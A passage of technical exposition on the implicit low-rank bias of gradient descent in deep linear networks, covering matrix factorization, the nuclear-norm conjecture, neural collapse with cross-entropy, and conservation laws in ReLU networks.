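With several outputs, the last layer is no longer a single row, so the rank-one argument fails. If the layers start balanced and the last one has rank five, every earlier layer has rank five too. From any other start, the proof of Lemma 2.6 now gives only

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D+\|W_L\|_F^2-\|W_L\|_2^2.$$

The last two terms cancel when the last layer has a single row. With several rows, they together measure that layer's weaker channels, which may grow. For example, if two layers each start as 0.1 times the 2 × 2 identity matrix and are trained to reproduce the identity under the squared loss, both remain multiples of the identity, so their stable rank stays at 2. Under the squared loss, the weights also usually stop growing once they fit the targets.

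With several outputs, the end-to-end map $W=W_L\cdots W_1$ can have rank as high as the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs. If many matrices fit the data, gradient descent may favour those of low rank, which would be a bias towards simpler functions.

A low-rank map can come from layers of higher rank. In a balanced network, each layer's singular values are the $L$-th roots of the map's. If the map has singular values 2 and 1, its stable rank is 1.25, but each layer's stable rank is 1.5 in a two-layer network and 1.87 in a ten-layer network.

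### Alignment with several outputs

Radhakrishnan and colleagues extended the definition of alignment to several outputs. A network is aligned if every layer can be written as $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$, where $U_k$ and $V_k$ are orthogonal matrices, $\Sigma_k$ is diagonal and $U_k=V_{k+1}$ for all neighbouring layers. Every output direction of a layer, not just the strongest, must therefore match an input direction of the next. The inner orthogonal matrices then cancel in the product, which leaves $W=U_L\Sigma_L\cdots\Sigma_1V_1^\top$, so each input direction in $V_1$ contributes to at most one output direction in $U_L$.

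They call alignment an invariant of training if gradient descent has some start from which the layers stay aligned, the directions inside the network stay fixed and the training error goes to zero. With one output, such a start exists whenever gradient descent can bring the loss to zero. With several outputs, it depends on the data. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs and those of $Y$ the targets. For three or more square layers of equal size and the squared loss, alignment is an invariant if and only if there are orthogonal matrices $U$ and $V$ that make both

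$$U^\top YX^\top V\quad\text{and}\quad V^\top XX^\top V$$

diagonal. The reason is that a step from an aligned network changes only the singular values if $U^\top(YX^\top-WXX^\top)V$ is diagonal. Since $W$ changes during training while the data stay the same, each of the two terms has to be diagonal separately.

If the targets are $Y=AX$ for some matrix $A$, the condition requires $A$ to send some set of principal axes of the inputs to perpendicular vectors. For example, let $A$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. If the two input coordinates are uncorrelated, the coordinate axes are principal axes and the condition holds. If the coordinates have equal size and a correlation of ½, the principal axes are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. $A$ sends them to $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which are 53° apart, so the condition fails.

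The condition always holds for autoencoding, where the targets are the inputs themselves, and for factorizing a fully known matrix. It fails for generic data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on nine random inputs with nine random targets, and the network started aligned but lost its alignment during training.

Balanced layers stay aligned under gradient flow for any data, but their shared directions rotate during training when this theorem's data condition fails. The condition therefore identifies the problems in which one can follow the singular values alone. The theorem covers whether training preserves existing alignment, but not whether layers that start unaligned become aligned later.

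A stronger negative result holds for convolutional layers. If every layer is a $k\times k$ matrix from a linear family with fewer than $k-1$ free parameters, no network can both be aligned and fit $k$ or more generic examples exactly, unless all its layers are multiples of the identity. A 3 × 3 filter acting on 4 × 4 images has nine parameters and gives $k=16$, so the result applies with 16 or more generic images.

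The proof uses the fact that an aligned network that fits the data must share its outermost directions with the least-squares map from inputs to targets. A family with so few parameters has too few sets of directions to match a generic map. The theorem rules out only exact alignment, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues also saw alignment break down with less data when they trained a linear convolutional network to reproduce a single handwritten digit.

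### Why large singular values grow faster

Depth can push the end-to-end map towards low rank even when the individual layers do not approach rank one. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

$$\dot W=-\sum_{k=1}^L(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\,G\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1).$$

If the layers start balanced, a channel of $W$ with output direction $u$, input direction $v$ and singular value $\sigma$ passes through one channel of gain $\sigma^{1/L}$ in each layer. In the $k$-th term, the product before $G$ scales $u$ by $\sigma^{2(L-k)/L}$, and the product after $G$ scales $v$ by $\sigma^{2(k-1)/L}$. The two exponents add up to $2-2/L$ for every $k$. Because $u$ and $v$ keep unit length, $\dot\sigma=u^\top\dot Wv$, and therefore

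$$\dot\sigma=L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}\,s,\qquad s=-u^\top Gv.$$

Here $s$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the channel's singular value $\sigma$ grows. The equation comes from *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019). With a single layer, $\dot\sigma=s$, so a singular value's current size doesn't affect its growth. With more layers, large singular values grow faster and small ones more slowly, and the effect strengthens with depth.

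In this example, two channels both start at 0.001, with constant pulls of 2 and 1. The table shows them when the stronger channel reaches 1.

| Layers | Time | Weaker singular value of the map | Weaker singular value of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.0060 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 0.0038 | 0.25 |

Adding a second layer makes the greatest difference, and adding a third reduces the weaker channel by another factor of five. The individual layers do not get closer to rank one in the same way (last column), partly because a map that starts at 0.001 needs larger initial weights in each layer when there are more layers.

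The same path appears in a real fitting problem, where the pulls aren't constant. Suppose we fit a 2 × 2 matrix $W$ to the single measurement $2W_{11}+W_{22}=2$. If $W$ starts at 0.001 times the identity, it stays diagonal, and the pulls on its two diagonal entries are 2 and 1 times the same error. As the error shrinks, training slows down, but the path doesn't change. The diagonal entries end near $(0.80,0.40)$ with one layer, $(0.98,0.03)$ with two and $(1.00,0.006)$ with three. All three solutions fit the data, but the deeper networks end much closer to a rank-one matrix.

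With one output, the map has only one singular value, so there is no weaker channel for depth to slow down.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Much of this work uses matrix completion, the task of predicting the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. Writing the unknown matrix as a product of matrices gives a deep linear network, an approach called matrix factorization. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the product can have any rank.

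In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied symmetric matrices of the form $UU^\top$ with a square $U$. In one experiment, the true matrix was 50 × 50 with rank two, and the data were 300 random linear measurements of it. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. Gradient descent with small steps, started near zero, still recovered the true matrix well.

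They conjectured that as the initialization shrinks to zero, gradient flow converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that fit the data. Minimizing the nuclear norm is a standard convex substitute for minimizing rank.

They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute with each other when training starts from a multiple of the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors, so each eigenvalue of the solution is proportional to the exponential of the total pull on it. As the starting multiple approaches zero, only the eigenvalues with the largest total pull stay above zero. In the example with $2W_{11}+W_{22}=2$, the non-negative solutions run from $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, and the two-layer network approaches $(1,0)$, which has the smallest sum.

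Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any greater depth, so in the commuting case all depths from two upwards lead to the smallest nuclear norm, although deeper networks get closer to it from a given small start. They also gave examples in which the limit isn't even a local minimum of the sum of the singular values raised to a power below one. This rules out the natural guess that deeper networks minimize such a sum, which is closer to rank than the nuclear norm is.

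Arora and colleagues nevertheless found an effect of depth in their experiments. They completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from varying numbers of entries. With many entries, networks of every depth found the true matrix, which also had the smallest nuclear norm. With few entries, the networks found matrices with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values) than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. Networks with three or four layers found matrices with lower effective rank and smaller errors on the missing entries than two-layer networks did. Arora and colleagues conjectured that no single norm could explain all these results.

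### Norms that grow while the rank falls

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved a strong version of that conjecture with a single small problem. Three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}?&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank two. Setting the missing entry to zero gives the smallest nuclear norm, with both singular values equal to 1. If the missing entry is a large number $x$, the singular values are about $x$ and $1/x$, so the matrix is nearly rank-one relative to its norm.

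Under gradient flow from a balanced start with two or more layers, the determinant of $W$ never changes sign. If it starts positive, $W_{11}W_{22}$ must stay above $W_{12}W_{21}$. As the loss falls, $W_{12}W_{21}$ approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so the missing entry, $W_{11}$, must grow without limit. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, $|W_{11}|$ must be at least about 70 when the loss is $10^{-4}$ and about 7,000 when it is $10^{-8}$. If the loss goes to zero, all norms of $W$ go to infinity while its effective rank falls to 1.

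A random start gives a positive determinant with probability one half under the usual symmetric distributions, and making the start smaller doesn't change the determinant's sign. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two layers whose initial product is a multiple of the identity. For other depths and starts, they relied on experiments. Replacing the known zero with a small non-zero number makes their lower bound on the norm finite, though the bound can still be far above the minimum.

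The 2017 conjecture assumes that training converges to a finite matrix, so the divergent example did not strictly refute it. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that meets this assumption. In a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix, the known entries are 1 in position (1,3) and a large number $R$ in positions (1,4) and (2,3). A rank-two matrix attains the smallest possible nuclear norm, $4R$. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization converges instead to a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm $2R^2+2$. For $R=100$, the two norms are 400 and 20,002.

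### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues also proposed that gradient flow, instead of minimizing a norm, behaves like an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm first uses gradient descent to fit the data with a rank-one matrix. If the result is not a global minimum, it adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and runs gradient descent again with rank two. It continues raising the rank by one until it reaches a global minimum. The final rank may not be the lowest that fits the data, because gradient descent can miss a global minimum at a lower rank.

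The connection with gradient flow comes from the behaviour near zero. For a symmetric matrix $W=UU^\top$ and a loss $\tfrac12f(W)$, the factor initially follows

$$\dot U\approx-\nabla f(0)\,U.$$

The component along each eigenvector of $-\nabla f(0)$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ then grows like $e^{\mu t}$. If the top eigenvalue is positive and unique, its direction dominates before $W$ is large enough for the approximation to fail. A smaller initialization makes this phase last longer and brings $W$ closer to rank one.

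Li and colleagues proved that, as the initialization shrinks to zero, the first phase of gradient flow follows the same path as the algorithm. If that path leads to a rank-one global minimum and $f$ is analytic, as in matrix completion, gradient flow ends there too. In later phases, when the rank-one matrix is only a saddle point, gradient flow escapes from it in the same direction as the algorithm if it arrives with a small component in that direction. Li and colleagues expect this in general but did not prove it for every problem.

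They tested the prediction on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three, using 30% of its entries. With small initial weights, gradient descent passed close to the same saddle points as the algorithm. It came much closer with three or more layers than with two.

### How small the start has to be

The weights stop growing under the squared loss, so the map's low-rank bias depends on the starting scale. The next table repeats the example with pulls of 2 and 1 and gives the map's weaker singular value when the stronger one reaches 1.

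| Starting value | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.0060 | 0.0038 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

With a starting scale of 0.1, there is little bias at any depth. With two layers, the weaker value shrinks only as the square root of the starting scale, whereas with three or more it stays within a fixed multiple of that scale. Li and colleagues proved a general version of this difference for the first phase, with the layers starting as multiples of the identity. They concluded that going from two layers to three makes the bias much easier to see at practical starting scales, but that further layers add little. The experiments by Arora and colleagues fit this, since shrinking the starting scale lowered the effective rank for two layers and made no visible difference for three.

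The map's rank also depends on how long training lasts. If we know the whole target matrix, only one map fits it, so the final rank is the target's rank. Suppose the target has singular values 2 and 1, and two layers start with a product of $10^{-6}$ times the identity. At time 5 the map's singular values are 1.99 and 0.02, but by time 10 they are 2.00 and 1.00. The low-rank phase is temporary, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes stopping during such a phase as itself a form of implicit bias.

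Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived conditions for this phase to occur in gradient descent with finite steps. The phase begins once gradient descent has learned the target's leading eigenvalues and ends when it starts to learn the next one, so the gap between the leading eigenvalues and the next must be large enough. They measure effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm, and prove that the phase still occurs when the target contains a small error. Their results assume a fully known target and identical layers that start as multiples of the identity.

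Some of the benefit of depth may not come from gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization and compares gradient descent with drawing random weights until they fit the data. The random solutions predict missing data worse as the layers get wider, while gradient descent still predicts well. But the random solutions improve as the network gets deeper, so low error in a deep factorization is not by itself evidence of a bias in the training method.

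The 2020 counterexample disproved the nuclear-norm conjecture, and no other explicit function has replaced the nuclear norm. Vardi describes the bias as a heuristic for minimizing rank. Support has grown more gradually for the idea that training moves from one saddle point to the next, with the rank rising along the way. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists proofs for diagonal linear networks and, under assumptions on the data, for some two-layer networks, but calls the wider claim a conjecture. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) makes the idea precise for two-layer linear networks: as the initialization shrinks to zero, the weights at suitable intermediate times converge to saddle points that contain only the directions learned so far.

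## Does depth lower the rank of a linear classifier with many classes?

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. On separable data, the weights grow without limit under cross-entropy but not under the squared loss. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies deep linear networks trained with cross-entropy and without weight decay. In its model, depth favours maps of lower rank, down to rank two in the limit of infinite depth, but training does not always end at the favoured map.

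### The model and neural collapse

The network has one output for each of $K$ classes and predicts the class with the largest output. If $c$ is the correct class and $z$ the vector of outputs, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ln\Bigl(1+\sum_{c'\neq c}e^{-(z_c-z_{c'})}\Bigr).$$

With two classes, this loss reduces to the logistic loss of the difference between the two outputs. The margin is now the smallest amount, across all examples, by which the correct class's output exceeds the largest other output.

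The inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each training example, so the first weight matrix has a separate column for each example, and training can change each column independently. Researchers call this the unconstrained features model. Each column stands for the features that a large nonlinear network would compute from that example, and the other matrices stand for the network's last layers. The data have no structure apart from their labels, and they are always separable.

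In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in trained image classifiers they named neural collapse. Late in training, the features of all examples in a class converge to a single vector. Once their average is subtracted, these $K$ class vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the rows of the last weight matrix line up with them. The vectors form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For ten classes they span nine dimensions, and any two are 96.4° apart.

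In the linear model with one example per class, neural collapse means that the matrix of outputs is a multiple of

$$S=I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. This matrix has $K-1$ non-zero singular values, all equal, so its rank is $K-1$. With two classes the rank is one, as in a network with a single output.

A rank-one map cannot classify more than two classes. Its outputs are all multiples of one vector $u$, so the largest output belongs to the class with either the largest or the smallest entry of $u$. Rank two is enough for any number of classes. One can place the class vectors at different points on a circle and use the input's inner product with each vector as that class's output.

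### When neural collapse stops being the best solution

Once the total loss falls below $\ln 2$, Lyu and Li's theory implies that the weights can converge in direction only to KKT points of the margin problem. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is a local optimum of this problem but not the global one if the network has two hidden layers and at least six classes, or three or more hidden layers and at least four classes.

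With $L$ weight matrices, one more than the number of hidden layers, the smallest total squared norm of layers that multiply to a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$ is

$$L\sum_j\sigma_j^{2/L},$$

which extends the earlier formula for one output. Suppose a map reaches a margin of 1 with $r$ singular values, all equal to $s$. At the minimum, every layer has $r$ singular values equal to $s^{1/L}$. Rescaling each layer to norm one, as in Ji and Telgarsky's corollary, then gives a margin of

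$$\frac{1}{s\,r^{L/2}}.$$

A low-rank map usually needs larger singular values to separate the classes, but their size $s$ enters the formula only once. The rank factor grows with every layer, because a layer of norm one with $r$ equal channels scales each channel by $1/\sqrt r$. Low-rank matrices therefore lose less norm when multiplied. The product of four such layers has norm 0.354 with two channels and 0.037 with nine.

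For ten classes with one example each, the next table compares neural collapse with three other arrangements of the class vectors:

- Five opposite pairs along perpendicular axes, with $r=5$ and $s=2$.
- The midpoints of the ten edges of a regular simplex with five corners, with $r=4$ and $s=3$.
- Ten evenly spaced points on a circle, with $r=2$ and $s=5/(1-\cos36°)\approx26.2$.

Neural collapse has $r=9$ and $s=1$.

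| Hidden layers | Neural collapse (rank 9) | Pairs (rank 5) | Edge midpoints (rank 4) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1111 | 0.1000 | 0.0833 | 0.0191 |
| 2 | 0.0370 | 0.0447 | 0.0417 | 0.0135 |
| 3 | 0.0123 | 0.0200 | 0.0208 | 0.0095 |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0089 | 0.0104 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0052 | 0.0048 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 | 0.0034 |

The circle does worse than neural collapse with three hidden layers but better with four. Neighbouring classes on the circle are 36° apart, so for output matrices of the same norm, the circle's margin is about a twelfth of neural collapse's. The circle's output matrix is 9.5 times as large as neural collapse's with three hidden layers, which is not enough to make up for the smaller margin, and 20 times as large with four, which is. As depth increases, the rank of the best of these four arrangements falls from nine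 to five, then four and finally two, although arrangements outside the table may do better.

The theorem's thresholds come from comparing neural collapse with the pairs. For an even number of classes, the pairs have $r=K/2$ and $s=2$, so they have the larger margin when

$$2^{2/L}<2\left(1-\frac1K\right).$$

This never holds with one hidden layer ($L=2$). It holds for six or more classes with two hidden layers, and for four or more classes with three hidden layers. For odd $K$, Garrod and colleagues leave one class unpaired, and the comparison is slightly less favourable. With three classes, neural collapse already has the lowest possible rank, two.

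Neural collapse remains a local optimum because small moves towards a better arrangement require larger weights. With ten classes and three hidden layers, moving the output matrix in a straight line from neural collapse to the pairs first raises the squared norm each layer needs for a margin of 1 from 9 to 9.06, then lowers it to 7.07. Gradient flow that is already converging to neural collapse may therefore never reach the better solution.

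*Neural collapse vs. low-rank bias* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2024) had already proved that neural collapse stops being optimal in deeper networks with nonlinear layers trained with weight decay. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) found the same thresholds for depth and number of classes in linear networks with cross-entropy. The 2026 result shows that an explicit penalty such as weight decay is not necessary.

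### Very deep networks

As depth grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value, so the sum $\sum_j\sigma_j^{2/L}$ approaches the rank. The best solution in the limit therefore has rank two, the lowest rank that can separate more than two classes. Garrod and colleagues proved that its class vectors are evenly spaced on a circle. They assumed that all examples of a class share the same output vector, that the output matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and that all class vectors have the same length.

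Such a circle is an example of a softmax code, an arrangement that *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had previously found in networks with a narrow hidden layer. If a hidden layer has fewer than $K-1$ units, the class vectors have too few dimensions for neural collapse and must form some other arrangement. Depth can thus favour the same solutions as a narrow layer, even when every layer is wide.

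For finite depth, the evidence for this correspondence is experimental. Garrod and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers and sorted the results by the rank $r$ of their output matrices. The margins closely matched those of networks with a single hidden layer of $r$ units. Networks with ten hidden layers sometimes reached rank two, with the classes spaced around a circle. Both sets of runs used a little weight decay for the first 200,000 of their 300,000 epochs (passes through the data) to help them converge. The results therefore show that these solutions persist after weight decay is removed, but not that training finds them without it.

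### The early stages of training

The margin problem describes the end of training, which the weights approach extremely slowly. To study earlier stages, Garrod and colleagues initialized the weights so that the singular vectors of the output matrix come from a Hadamard matrix, a matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s with perpendicular rows. The cross-entropy gradient then leaves these directions unchanged, so only the singular values change. This requires $K$ to be a power of two.

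With balanced layers, each singular value $a_i$ follows the equation from the previous section. While the outputs are small, it becomes approximately

$$\dot a_i=a_i^{2-2/L}(1-a_i),$$

in rescaled units of time and size. Nothing in the data favours one channel over another here, unlike in the matrix-fitting example, where one pull was twice as strong. The channels differ only in where they start. Suppose that one singular value starts twice as large as another and then grows fifty-fold, with both still small. The ratio between them stays at about 2 with one hidden layer, but reaches about 7.5 with two and 15 with three.

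This growth of small differences makes neural collapse unstable early in training if there are two or more hidden layers. It becomes a stable direction only once the correct class's score exceeds every other class's by more than $K(1-2/L)$. With 16 classes and three hidden layers, the required lead is 8, by which point the loss has already fallen to about 0.005. The singular values may then be so unequal that the network converges to a lower-rank solution, because some low-rank directions are also stable.

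In one of their examples, with 16 classes and two hidden layers, eight singular values start at 0.2 and the other seven at 0.1. Garrod and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two groups then grows forever if it starts above

$$\left(\frac{K}{K-2}\right)^{L/(L-2)},$$

which is 1.49 in this case. The starting ratio is 2, so the network converges to the pairs, which have rank eight. With three hidden layers, a starting ratio above 1.31 would be enough.

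This cannot happen with one hidden layer. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025), by the same three authors, proves that gradient flow in that case always converges to neural collapse from a Hadamard initialization with positive singular values, but an unfavourable initialization can still keep training near a saddle point for arbitrarily long.

In simulations with 16 classes, the entropy-based effective rank of the output matrix after long training fell from 15 with one hidden layer to about 4 in very deep networks. Four is the lowest rank that can separate 16 classes with Hadamard directions, so training from these starts cannot reach the rank-two circle. Larger starting values led to higher final ranks because they shortened the phase that amplifies differences. Simulations from small random weights behaved similarly, but a proof exists only for the Hadamard start.

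### Why width favours neural collapse

Random starting weights can counteract the effect of depth. When a network is very wide, multiplying by one of its random weight matrices nearly preserves the lengths of a fixed set of vectors and the angles between them. If the weights are also small, the network initially gives every class almost the same probability. Garrod and colleagues proved that, as the width goes to infinity and the weights shrink to zero, the initial change in the outputs becomes proportional to $S$, the neural-collapse matrix.

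All $K-1$ singular values then start to grow at nearly the same rate. Neural collapse is unstable at this stage, but small differences between the singular values take time to build up, so the outputs can become large enough for neural collapse to be stable before the singular values have separated much.

Their simulations with ten classes and three hidden layers agree with this explanation, since wider networks ended with output matrices of higher effective rank. But with 100 units per layer, one run ended near neural collapse with an effective rank of 8.9, while another ended at 4.3. The second figure is close to the rank of the table's largest-margin arrangement for three hidden layers.

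### Tests with ResNet-20

Garrod and colleagues also trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier with skip connections, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave it a head of fully connected layers with ReLU units. They used no weight decay and trained in batches of 10,000 images to approximate gradient descent on the full data. Training lasted 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, and the networks fitted almost all the training images early on.

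They measured the rank of the learned classifier by averaging the outputs over the images in each class and computing the effective rank of the resulting $10\times10$ matrix. The effective rank was about 9 with a one-layer head, as neural collapse predicts. In heads with 50 units per layer, it fell as depth increased up to eight layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In three-layer heads, it generally rose as width increased from 50 to 200 on both data sets. They ran each setting five times.

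These trends match the linear model, even though the heads contained ReLU units. However, they concern the rank of the classifier's average outputs, not the ranks of its weight matrices. In the linear model, these ranks agree in the limit because every layer of a KKT point has the same rank as the output matrix, but they may differ in a ReLU network.

Some of the trend with depth might also reflect how far each network's training had progressed. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that depth and width change how long neural collapse takes. In one of Rupa's tests with cross-entropy, a network classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but after 600 epochs the variation within classes was still more than 7.6% of the variation between them. The ResNet runs were much longer, but comparing ranks after a fixed number of epochs still cannot fully separate how fast a network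 trains from the rank it would eventually reach.

Across 45 MNIST models with different head depths and widths, those with lower effective rank tended to classify new images less accurately. Garrod and colleagues attribute this to smaller margins. In the linear model, a low-rank solution can have a larger margin than a higher-rank one relative to the size of its weights, but a smaller margin relative to the size of its outputs, as the circle does with four hidden layers. The test did not vary rank independently of depth and width, so it does not establish that low rank caused the errors. High rank does not guarantee good accuracy either, since an untrained random network can have high rank.

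Garrod and colleagues caution that their model describes optimization in networks with many more parameters than the data require, and may describe smaller or more constrained networks less well. The model does not directly address generalization. They also note that data complexity, batch size, learning rate and the scale of the initial weights could all affect the results in real networks.

### Networks with skip connections

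In some architectures, depth has the opposite effect. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, studied networks with skip connections and layer normalization, which fixes the length of each feature vector. They proved that with weight decay, the global optima get closer to neural collapse as the number of blocks grows. In their experiments on image data, deeper networks also showed more collapse.

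The two results are compatible. In a plain linear network, the signal passes through every weight matrix, so each additional layer increases the penalty for a high rank. With skip connections, each block only has to change the features slightly. In the limit studied by Súkeník and colleagues, the penalty on the blocks vanishes, leaving only the penalty on the last layer, so depth no longer increases the penalty for a high rank. But their theorem concerns the best solutions under weight decay and does not show that gradient descent reaches them.

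Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections may help explain why neural collapse is so common in practice. Most of the networks in the original 2020 experiments had them. VGG, which has no skip connections and most closely resembles their model, showed the weakest convergence to neural collapse.

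## How much of the proof survives in ReLU networks?

The proof for linear networks relies on the last layer being a single row and on gradient flow conserving a matrix computed from the weights of each pair of neighbouring layers. A ReLU network with one output also has a single-row last layer, but gradient flow generally conserves only the diagonal of that matrix.

### Where the conservation law breaks

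A ReLU network applies $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$ to the input of every hidden neuron. A neuron is active on an example if its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero.

Consider the neurons between layers $k$ and $k+1$. For training example $i$, let $z_i$ be the vector of their inputs and $r_i$ the vector of derivatives of the average loss with respect to their outputs. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The two products that were equal in a linear network are now

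$$W_{k+1}^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_{k+1}}=\sum_i r_iz_i^\top D_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_k}W_k^\top=\sum_i D_ir_iz_i^\top.$$

In a linear network every $D_i$ is the identity, so the sums agree. With ReLUs, each example's term has zeros in the columns of the inactive neurons in the first sum, and in their rows in the second. The entry for neurons $u$ and $v$ therefore includes an example in the first sum only if $v$ is active on it, and in the second only if $u$ is. The sums still agree on the diagonal, where $u=v$, and for any two neurons that are active on exactly the same examples. Other entries generally differ.

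### One conserved quantity per neuron

The diagonal gives the law that Du and colleagues proved for ReLU networks of any depth. If $w_u$ is the vector of weights into neuron $u$ and $a_u$ the vector of weights out of it, then under gradient flow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w_u\|^2-\|a_u\|^2\right)=0.$$

The symmetry behind this law is smaller than in a linear network. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, but mixing different neurons changes it, because the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. The law also holds for leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and for neurons with a bias, which counts as one more incoming weight.

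Summing the law over all neurons shows that the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers stays constant, as in a linear network. For convolutional layers, Du and colleagues proved only this layer-wide law. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) found a separate law for each hidden channel of a two-layer convolutional ReLU network.

None of this constrains the rank much. The diagonal of $W_kW_k^\top$ contains the squared lengths of the rows of $W_k$, while the rank depends on the angles between them. A layer whose rows all have length 1 could be the identity matrix, which has full rank, or it could have identical rows and rank one.

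Training doesn't always bring a ReLU network's first weight matrix closer to rank one. Suppose a network with two ReLU neurons and one output is trained on the points $(1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.1,1)$, both with label $+1$. Each neuron's incoming weights start with length 0.1 and point at a different one of the two points, and both output weights start at 0.1. Each neuron is inactive on the other neuron's point, so its gradient comes only from its own point. Both neurons grow at the same rate and never change direction.

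With the logistic loss, the loss goes to zero and the norms go to infinity. Both conserved quantities are zero throughout, so every neuron is perfectly balanced, but the stable rank of the first layer stays at 1.67. Without the ReLUs, the 2018 theorem would apply to the same data and starting weights, and the stable rank would go to 1.

### Neurons that are active on the same examples

Le and Jegelka recovered part of the matrix law for networks with one output and no biases. They separated the size of each weight from its sign. A positive factor can move through a ReLU, as in $-2\,\sigma(3x)=-\sigma(6x)$, so they could move the sizes of all the weights back to the inputs, one layer at a time. This leaves a fixed network whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. It has one input for each path through the original network, equal to the input coordinate where the path starts times the sizes of all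 the weights along it.

The fixed network depends only on the signs of the original weights. If no weight changes sign, training changes only the path products, and each weight appears at most once in each product. Le and Jegelka call this the stable sign regime. It lets them differentiate through the network despite each ReLU's kink at zero.

If the weights converge in direction to a limit with no zero entries, their signs eventually stop changing, because the rescaled weights stay close to the limit. A neuron can still keep switching on and off on an example if its rescaled input on that example tends to zero, so stable signs don't imply that each neuron stays active on a fixed set of examples.

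In this regime, Le and Jegelka proved that if two neurons $u$ and $v$ in the same layer are active on the same examples, gradient flow conserves

$$w_u^\top w_v-a_u^\top a_v.$$

The full matrix law therefore holds for any group of neurons that share an activation pattern, such as neurons active on the whole training set. The two neurons in the example above have opposite patterns, and for them $w_u^\top w_v-a_u^\top a_v$ decreases without bound.

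Their Lemma 4 shows, by contrast, that the matrix law does not hold for whole ReLU layers. The proof considers an active neuron $u$ and an inactive neuron $v$. Suppose there is a single training example, on which $u$ has input 1 and $v$ has input $-10$, and their output weights are 1 and 0.1. Only $u$'s weights move. If the loss pulls the output upwards with strength $g$, then $w_u^\top w_v$ changes at the rate $-10g$ and $a_ua_v$ at the rate $0.1g$. Under the matrix law, these rates would be equal.

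The proof of the lemma shows that the law can fail and generally does. The lemma's wording suggests a stronger claim, that the law fails at almost every moment of training. Le and Jegelka leave open whether a symmetric initialization could prevent the failure.

### Linear layers at the end of a ReLU network

Their main positive result, Theorem 2, covers any feedforward ReLU network followed by several linear layers. If the linear layers are fully connected, each neighbouring pair obeys the full matrix law, and the last layer is a single row. The 2018 argument therefore applies from the output back to the first ReLU. In each of these linear layers, the squares of all the singular values except the largest add up to at most a constant $D$, as in a linear network. If the norms go to infinity, each rescaled linear layer approaches a rank-one matrix and aligns with its neighbours.

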